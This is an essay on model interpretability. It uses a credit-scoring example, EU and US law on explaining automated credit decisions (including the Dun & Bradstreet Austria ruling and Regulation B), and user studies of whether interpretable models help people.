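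The *internal validator* checks the model independently of the people who built it and decides whether the lender may use it. The validator can catch undisclosed changes to the data or settings by retraining the model on the same files, and can compare the model's weights with what experienced lenders know. A negative weight on late payments would need as much explaining as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. Neither check measures the error rate, which requires a test on held-out files.

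With twelve models a year, the validator may prefer to approve the training procedure once and limit how far each weight can change before a person reviews the model again. Algorithmic transparency makes it reasonable to approve the procedure in advance. The validator also needs decomposability to set sensible limits, because judging whether a change is suspiciously large requires knowing what the weight represents.

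A *loan officer* has perhaps ten minutes with the applicant. The officer can't change the cutoff, but can correct an entry or send the file to a colleague for review. The breakdown of the score shows that late payments added 1.6, more than any other entry, so the officer should check that entry first. Knowing that the weights are the unique best ones doesn't help with either the correction or the review. The officer should look at contributions rather than weights alone because, as Lipton noted in KDnuggets, a feature with a large weight explains few of the differences between people if it has the same value for 95% of them. The breakdown leaves out anything the lender never recorded, such as a better-paid job that starts next week.

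The *refused applicant* has to choose whether to contest the decision, improve the application or try another lender. Someone with the formula can work out which changes would have led to approval.

| Change to the application | Log-odds | Probability of default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 65% | Refused |
| One late payment instead of two | −0.2 | 45% | Approved |
| Debt ratio of 0.35 instead of 0.6 | −0.03 | 49% | Approved |
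| 12 years of credit history instead of 5 | −0.1 | 48% | Approved |

The applicant can't undo a payment that really was late, so the second row of the table mostly helps someone who can show that the record is wrong. The third row gives the applicant something to work toward, and the last requires waiting seven years. The table can't show whether 50% is a fair cutoff, or whether paying off debts would make the applicant any less likely to default.

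Algorithmic transparency gives the applicant only one assurance, a proof that the model's weights don't depend on the random start of training. If they did, one training run might refuse a borderline applicant whom another would approve. The applicant has a reason to want somebody to have checked this, but doesn't need to follow the proof.

A *regulator* decides whether the lender broke the law, for instance by treating applicants differently because of their race. The regulator can retrain the model to confirm that the lender used the weights it reported, and can check whether race is among the features. But a lender can also discriminate through a *proxy*, a harmless-looking feature that tracks a protected one. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can work this way, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The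 meaning of a feature such as "months in current job" is plain, but its weight doesn't show how closely it tracks race, so the regulator also needs demographic data on the applicants.

In 2026, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule changed what an American regulator has to prove in credit discrimination cases. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule, in force since July 21, removed the "effects test" from the federal regulation on credit discrimination. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects, which a regulator could measure from the lender's decisions without reading any model. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* points out that lenders remain liable if they use neutral criteria as proxies with discriminatory intent. Intent is harder to find because the weights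 can show that a feature matters, but the reason for including it is more likely to be in the lender's emails and design documents.

### What a refused person can demand in Europe

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells such scores. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It claimed that a trade secret excused it from saying more.

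"Equal weighting" would explain little even in a model as simple as the lender's. If late payments and the debt ratio both had a weight of 1, our applicant's two late payments would add 2 to the log-odds, while the debt ratio would add only 0.6. The company also described CK's credit standing as very good, which contradicted the outcome.

In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had provided nothing new. CK challenged the city's decision in a Viennese court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert listed the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the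 same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information.

The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the GDPR required all this. In February 2025 the Court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court suggests that a company could tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

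The Court uses "algorithm" to mean the formula that produces a score, so the holding concerns the model and not the procedure that trained it. The holding also shows that a readable formula is not enough by itself. A lender that mailed the applicant its four weights might still fall short. The Court had in mind the kind of statement that tells the applicant, "with one late payment instead of two, we would have approved you."

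A lender with an unreadable model could produce the same sentence by changing one entry and rerunning it, so the judgment doesn't require anyone to use a decomposable model. But companies must also explain how they used a person's data, which is much easier when each entry contributes separately to the score. The Court went further here than Zednik's division between why and how, since "procedure" is at least partly about how.

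The Court ruled that a company that believes the information contains a trade secret or other people's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides what to disclose. The authority or court may therefore see the whole formula while the applicant gets a shorter account. The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow Austria's rule, which generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice only interprets the law, so it left the Austrian court to decide what CK should receive.

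### Reasons for refusal in the United States

An American lender has to give reasons for refusing credit whether or not it used a computer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it must notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Failing to meet the lender's internal standards and having too low a score are not specific enough reasons under the rule, CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

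The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons a lender gives must match factors it actually scored, even if the applicant can't see why those factors matter, as with the age of a car. The lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

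A lender can select the reasons by comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or of those who only just passed. Suppose all applicants average 0.5 late payments, a debt ratio of 0.4 and 10 years of credit history, while those who only just passed average 1 late payment, a debt ratio of 0.7 and 6 years.

| Feature | Applicant | Added risk compared with all applicants | Added risk compared with those who just passed |
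|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Debt ratio | 0.6 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Years of credit history | 5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Even when a model is fully decomposable, the reasons an applicant receives depend on the lender's choice of comparison. The debt ratio is a reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but it counts in the applicant's favor when the comparison is with those who just passed, so the lender would leave it out. The commentary accepts either method. An applicant whose list omitted the debt ratio would not learn that a ratio of 0.35 would have been enough for approval.

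In a release on a 2023 circular, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if they use "black-box credit models" that make the reasons difficult to identify. On May 12, 2025, the agency withdrew this circular and a similar one from 2022 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation itself remains, and it contains no exception for complex models. Cooley lists three changes in the 2026 rule, none of which concerns reasons for refusal. The rule drops the effects test, narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts credit programs for disadvantaged groups. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organizations challenged all three changes in a federal court in Massachusetts on October 29.

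Some states are adding duties of their own. From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions about customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). The data alone doesn't give applicants the reasons for a refusal. An applicant can dispute a late payment on file without knowing how much it counted, but can't tell whether correcting it will change the result.

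### Stakes, time and retraining

Tomsett and colleagues describe a scenario in which a driver uses a phone to plan a route. The driver enters the destination, chooses the route and puts up with the traffic, and so is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. A bad route wastes a few minutes, and the driver soon notices, so neither form of understanding is worth much effort.

A judge may consult a prediction about whether a defendant would be dangerous if released on bail. A mistake can keep someone in jail, and the judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Similarly, a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. When people can't discover a model's mistakes through experience, they have more reason to inspect the model before relying on it.

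Whether someone can read a model can depend on how much time they have. The hospital readmission model would take more than 74 hours to read at a minute per graph. A validator could set aside two weeks for that, but a doctor on a ward could not, and would need the few terms that matter most for the current patient.

Frequent retraining makes past decisions harder to investigate. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an examiner who looks into an old decision needs the system to respond as it did at the time, and reproducing those responses can be very expensive if the system updates constantly. Our lender would have to keep only 48 numbers a year. If it retrained every hour, it would produce 8,760 models a year, and no one would read them all. Assurance would then have to come mostly from guarantees about training and automatic limits on the weights.

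Retraining also makes any advice to the applicant less reliable. Suppose the applicant spends a year lowering the debt ratio to 0.35, while retraining raises its weight from 2.5 to 2.7. The other entries are unchanged, so the log-odds are now 0.045 and the probability of default is 51%. The lender refuses again, although its advice was correct when given.

### Gaming a model that people can read

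Tomsett and colleagues note that lenders may worry about applicants gaming a model they understand well. An applicant with log-odds of 0.5, a 62% probability of default, could borrow from a relative to pay off debts worth a fifth of their income. This would lower their debt ratio by 0.2 and their log-odds by 0.5, just enough for approval. After getting the loan, they could borrow the money again and repay the relative. The lender would have approved someone whose real risk was still about 62%.

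If many people did this, the debt ratio would predict default less well, and retraining would probably give it a smaller weight. Paying off debts would then lower a person's predicted risk by less, even for people who had truly paid them off.

Explaining some features is riskier than explaining others. An applicant can rearrange debts in an afternoon but can't easily erase a late payment, so the lender risks little by explaining how late payments count. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a system's owner could give each role a different level of access, so that a regulator sees everything and applicants see only part.

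There is also a case for telling applicants the rules. Yeung and Weller (2018), in *How is ‘transparency’ understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, cite the principle that laws must be public so that people know in advance what they require and can change their behavior. They mention an argument that extends this principle to profiling by private organizations. Someone who reads the lender's rule and pays off their debts for good is doing what a public rule is supposed to encourage. The lender loses only when applicants can improve their score without reducing the risk, and then the choice of feature is partly to blame.

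### Would testing work better?

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that the "black box problem" is as real or as important as most people assume. Part of the complaint, which resembles Lipton's, is that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that prompted the demand for interpretability. Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to some other end, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be more direct ways to reach it.

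The lender's case supports this in several ways. The validator measures the error rate on held-out files, whether or not the model is readable. A regulator who suspects that a model penalizes certain neighborhoods could submit 1,000 applications twice, changing only the address, and count how many decisions change. This test works just as well on a neural network. Even the fact most useful to the applicant, that one fewer late payment would have meant approval, comes from a small test.

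Zednik argues that critics who think opacity hinders only a system's creators overlook how many kinds of people depend on the system and how much their needs differ. This is true, but it does little to answer Krishnan, because people with different needs could run different tests.

Testing on held-out records would not have exposed the misleading pattern about asthma in the pneumonia data, but experts noticed it because they could read the model. Someone reading a small enough model may find a problem that nobody thought to test for.

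In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a middle position on medical models, arguing that opacity is a problem insofar as it hinders efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the data it was built on or to help doctors and machines make good decisions together. A lender could apply the same standard. Good test results at home would be weak evidence that its model works for applicants in a new country, but an analyst who could read the features might see that "years of credit history" means little for people who have just arrived there.

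Testing also doesn't give refused applicants the reasons for their refusal, which they may be owed. A lender that proves its model is right about 88% of applicants has given a good reason to use the model, but not a reason for refusing any particular applicant. Yeung and Weller argue that people want to know the reasons for their treatment, in terms they can understand, so that they can judge whether it was justified. They write that an explanation is necessary, but not sufficient, to establish that a decision was legally justified.

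Explanations need tests too. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* argues that most methods for making complex models intelligible disregard error rates and severe testing. The breakdown of the loan score is exact, so there is nothing to estimate. But if a lender with an unreadable model blames a refusal on late payments, someone should lower the number of late payments and see whether the decision changes. The Austrian expert seems to have wanted both a formula that CK could read and a year of other scores to check it against.

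## What studies of users have found

A model whose weights have plain meanings may not help anyone make better decisions. To test whether seeing inside the model helps, researchers give people the same predictions with and without showing them the model's parts, then compare what they do.

### One model shown in four ways

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online and asked them to estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

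The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. One group had a model that used only two of these facts and could see its weights:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Of the other four groups, one had the same model with its weights hidden, two had a model that used all eight facts, one with its weights visible and one with them hidden, and the last had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which both models predicted the same price, to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it.

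After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* gives the averages for ten ordinary apartments.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
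|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who could see two weights were much better at predicting the model's output. People who could see eight were the worst, although eight is well below the 20 parameters that Lipton thought most people could simulate. They could probably have done the arithmetic with enough time, but they were paid a flat $2.50, so they had little reason to. The eight-weight model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which the researchers say might have confused people.

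Understanding the simple model better didn't make people follow it more closely. Their estimates were as far from the model's predictions as those of people who were shown a model with eight features and hidden weights. All four groups would have done better by copying the model, whose average error was about $165,000, judging by the prices in the paper's appendix.

### Missing the model's mistakes

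The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model's estimate is $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even a useless one. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. They also did worse on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000, while people without any model did best on it.

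Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had thought visible weights might help people correct such mistakes. They repeated the experiment with 750 new participants, dividing the prices by ten in case New York's prices had confused people, and got similar results.

In a third experiment, about 1,000 people priced every apartment before learning about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. Someone who started at $800,000, saw a prediction of $1 million and settled on $900,000 would have moved halfway. Once again, people shown a two-feature model with visible weights moved no further toward its predictions than people shown an eight-feature model with hidden weights. But this time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

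The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout, and that pricing the apartment first had made them notice it. They tested this by showing half of another 800 people a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again kept people closer to the inflated prices when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first, or hiding the weights until someone wants to see them.

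The researchers had used the weights to design the trap, since anyone looking for a fault could see that $350,000 per bathroom would overprice some apartments. Reading the weights seems to have helped when the aim was to find where the model would fail, but not when people were pricing one apartment after another. The lender's validator looks for failures in the model, while its loan officer uses the model on one application after another. An officer busy checking that late payments added 1.6 to a score might not notice that the file gives a 25-year-old 30 years of credit history.

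These participants were laypeople working on one task, so experts might behave differently.

### Curves and control

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here repeats the apartment experiments. The closest is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), a replication of a different 2018 finding that people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its predictions.

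In one study, 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and earned more for accurate predictions. Before starting, 180 of them had to decide whether to rely on a generalized additive model. About half of all participants saw the model's curves.

| Comparison | Chose to rely on the model |
|---|---|
| Saw the curves | 63.9% |
| Did not see the curves | 60.2% |
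| Could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles | 73.9% |
| Could not adjust predictions | 51.1% |

The effect of adjustment was statistically significant, but the effect of the curves was not. People who saw the curves had an average error of 109 bicycles, compared with 116 for those who didn't, a difference that could also be due to chance. The model's average error was about 80.

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the curves. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect on accuracy of the size they observed. They also showed the curves only once, before the task began, and did not measure whether participants studied them.

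### Asking how a formula behaves

Asking people to guess a model's output tests simulatability. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure decomposability as well, using an online quiz about mathematical formulas. They advertised the quiz to university research groups, on Twitter and on a Reddit forum about mathematics, and got 334 responses. Each person answered four multiple-choice questions on simulatability and four on decomposability.

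To test simulatability, participants had to calculate a formula's output or pick its graph. One question required the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is about −1, so the answer is about −41.

For decomposability, people had to describe how a formula behaves when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. One question was whether 5√(sin(x − 3.14)) is bounded and always defined as x goes from −1 to 1. It is bounded, but it isn't defined when x is positive, because the sine is then negative and has no real square root.

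The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence to get an interpretability score, and fitted a formula that predicts it as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings of one non-arithmetic operation in another

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. The lender's log-odds formula has three variables, four constants and six operations, all arithmetic, so it scores 79.1 − 2.6 − 3.0 = 73.5. The much shorter formula sin(√x) scores only 66.2, because it contains two non-arithmetic operations, one inside the other. According to this measure, nesting lowers a score more than length does, but the measure accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores.

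Virgolin and colleagues combined the answers to both types of question, so their results don't include a separate score for decomposability. Their quiz also tested only part of decomposability, because variables such as x₁ didn't stand for anything. Rossberg and colleagues' scale covers people's understanding of a model's inputs, but none of the researchers in these studies measured both parts together.

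*Rules or Weights?* (2026) reports that people were less accurate when working backward from a desired result than when working forward to a prediction. A refused applicant usually needs to work backward. Calculating the score for a debt ratio of 0.35 takes one multiplication and some addition. To find a debt ratio that would be low enough, the applicant has to see that the log-odds must fall by 0.6, divide that by the weight of 2.5, and subtract the result, 0.24, from the current ratio. The paper also notes that earlier user studies have had conflicting results on whether linear models or rules help people more.

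People can also predict a model's decisions well while misunderstanding how it makes them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial data, which let the researchers know the true rule and control how correct the explanations were. Moderately wrong explanations made people worse at predicting decisions, but even less correct explanations made little further difference, and fully correct ones didn't ensure good predictions. Some participants who predicted accurately still described the rule incorrectly. Someone could similarly predict many of the lender's refusals while mistakenly believing that it looks only at late payments.

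### Data scientists who misread their charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore models that used 1994 American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Six worked with an additive model and its curves. The other five worked with a model built from boosted trees and used SHAP to explain it. SHAP is a post-hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

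The researchers had prepared six common problems for the 11 participants to find. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. This made predicted income spike at 38. Only 4 participants questioned the spike. One who noticed it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same kind of job. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though a remark expressing confusion counted as finding one. They rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

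Most of these data scientists accepted or explained away a jump in income at exactly age 38, even though it contradicts common sense. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data contradicted medical knowledge in a similar way.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but were about as willing to deploy it. Only about a third of all respondents gave the model a neutral or low rating for readiness.

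People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP. This favors readable models, although the two groups also had different underlying models. Few people in either group understood the charts well. When asked, only 2% to 6%, depending on the chart, accurately described what the score axes meant, and about half did not understand them at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions, not the contributions of individual features.

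More experienced participants read the charts better and were less willing to use the model. Training might therefore help, but the tutorial that all participants received wasn't enough.

### Who asks for what

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, including several banks. They describe three roles in interpretability work: building a model, looking for its faults, and using it. Interviewees valued interpretability partly because it built trust between colleagues. In the lender's case, the engineer and an experienced loan officer could argue about a readable weight. Since 17 of the 22 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, the interviews mostly show what builders think other people need.

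In *Gamut* (2019), researchers gave professional data scientists an interactive tool for exploring models. The data scientists had different reasons for interpreting a model, and they adapted their explanations to the audience, often giving up some completeness for simplicity.

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build it or products based on it, and 56 who work on AI policy. The survey ran from October 2025 to April 2026. In it, 28% of users said current transparency practices reflected their needs "very well", compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

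All three groups most often wanted to know that outputs were accurate and that their data was private. Builders were more likely than users to list understanding how the system works among their top priorities. This doesn't fit well with Lipton's 2015 remark that demand for interpretability mostly comes from outside machine learning. But Lipton was thinking of models that make decisions about people, and users of a chatbot may mainly want to know whether its answer is true.

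Priorities also depended on the situation. In a low-stakes scenario, 12% of users put information about what the system should not be used for among the three most useful features, compared with 44% when the question was about health. Builders became more interested in features such as audits and information about training data when they had to choose between models. Policymakers' priorities hardly changed in their higher-stakes scenario, perhaps because they had to judge a chatbot's answer rather than make a regulatory decision.

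The survey bears on algorithmic transparency and decomposability only indirectly. Smith and colleagues asked about 13 features, including cited sources, confidence indicators, plain-language explanations and public documentation. Information about training data came closest to algorithmic transparency, but people can know what a model learned from without knowing whether training will reach a single solution. Plain-language explanations don't fit closely either, because they are usually post-hoc. The survey also measured what people believed was available. Only 29% of users had heard of system cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, compared with 73% of builders, so some users probably reported information as missing when it was public.

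### Language models as participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead of human participants. They give the language model some inputs, another model's predictions for them and an explanation of that model. The language model then predicts the other model's outputs for new inputs. If it does better with the explanation than without it, the explanation gets a good score.

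Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can score well at predicting another model's answers without relying on the explanations they are given. In one of their tasks, a model classifies people as dentists, physicians or surgeons from short biographies. A language model can work out the profession from the biography itself, and its prediction of the other model's answer will often be right because both models are good at the task.

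To make the model's answers harder to predict, the researchers chose test cases so that the model under study was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A language model that always gave the true answer would therefore score only 50%. On several datasets, language models still scored above 70% when they saw only the task and the names of the possible answers, without any explanation or any of the other model's earlier predictions. They must have anticipated at least 40% of its mistakes.

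In the biography task, one explanation listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" as evidence for "dentist", while another listed words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". The second seems much less helpful, but both got the same average score of about 71%.

Researchers can hide the names of the answers, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0". The language model then has to learn what Class 0 means from the examples and the explanation. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different problem. They tested a fake explanation that named the predicted profession but contained no information about how the model being explained made its decisions. It beat all the real methods they compared it with, because it revealed which profession each label stood for.

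They recommend including this kind of fake explanation as a check, and using more cases in which the model being explained is wrong. Their experiments covered post-hoc explanations of text classifiers, not readable models like the lender's. Most of the language models did slightly better with explanations, especially on harder tasks, so the results don't show that the language models ignored the explanations.

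The same problem could easily arise with loans. A language model would probably predict that a lender refused somebody with six late payments even if it hadn't read the lender's formula. A better test would use a case where the formula gives a surprising answer.

*Rules or Weights?* uses a program that imitates human reasoning, including limited memory and a tendency to trade accuracy for speed. The program's answers matched those of human participants better than simple substitutes such as a decision tree did, and it mostly reproduced their difficulty with working backward. A language model that processes eight weights perfectly would not show that people find that many overwhelming.

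### Comparing the two forms directly

None of the studies described here compares algorithmic transparency with decomposability. The experiments vary what participants can see of a finished model or its explanation, and none of them gives participants a guarantee about training.

A direct comparison could copy the design of the apartment experiments. All participants would work with the lender's loan model and see the same predictions. One group would see the named features and their weights, a second would get the proof that training has a single solution, a third would get both, and a fourth would get neither. The participants should be model validators or data scientists, since most laypeople could not use the proof.

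Some questions would be about training, such as whether the random start could explain why two training runs on the same files ended with different weights. Others would be about the finished model, such as which entry contributed most to a refusal. Useful questions of this second kind in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) include how the output changes when two features change at once and what value of one feature would produce a given prediction.

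We expect the proof to help with questions about training and the weights to help with questions about the model, so confirming this would teach us less than testing whether either one misleads people. Someone who reads that training finds "the single best solution" might conclude that the model is right, even if the labels in the files are wrong. The experiment should therefore include faults the proof can't reveal, such as swapped labels, and measure how often people still approve the model. People given both the proof and the weights might also do worse than people given only one, as the people with eight visible weights did.

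Researchers would need to show participants enough wrong predictions to test whether they notice the errors. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which people classify ten items with help from a model that is right 80% of the time. Researchers should record participants' confidence as well as their accuracy, because the data scientists who missed most of the problems in the census model were confident that they understood its charts.
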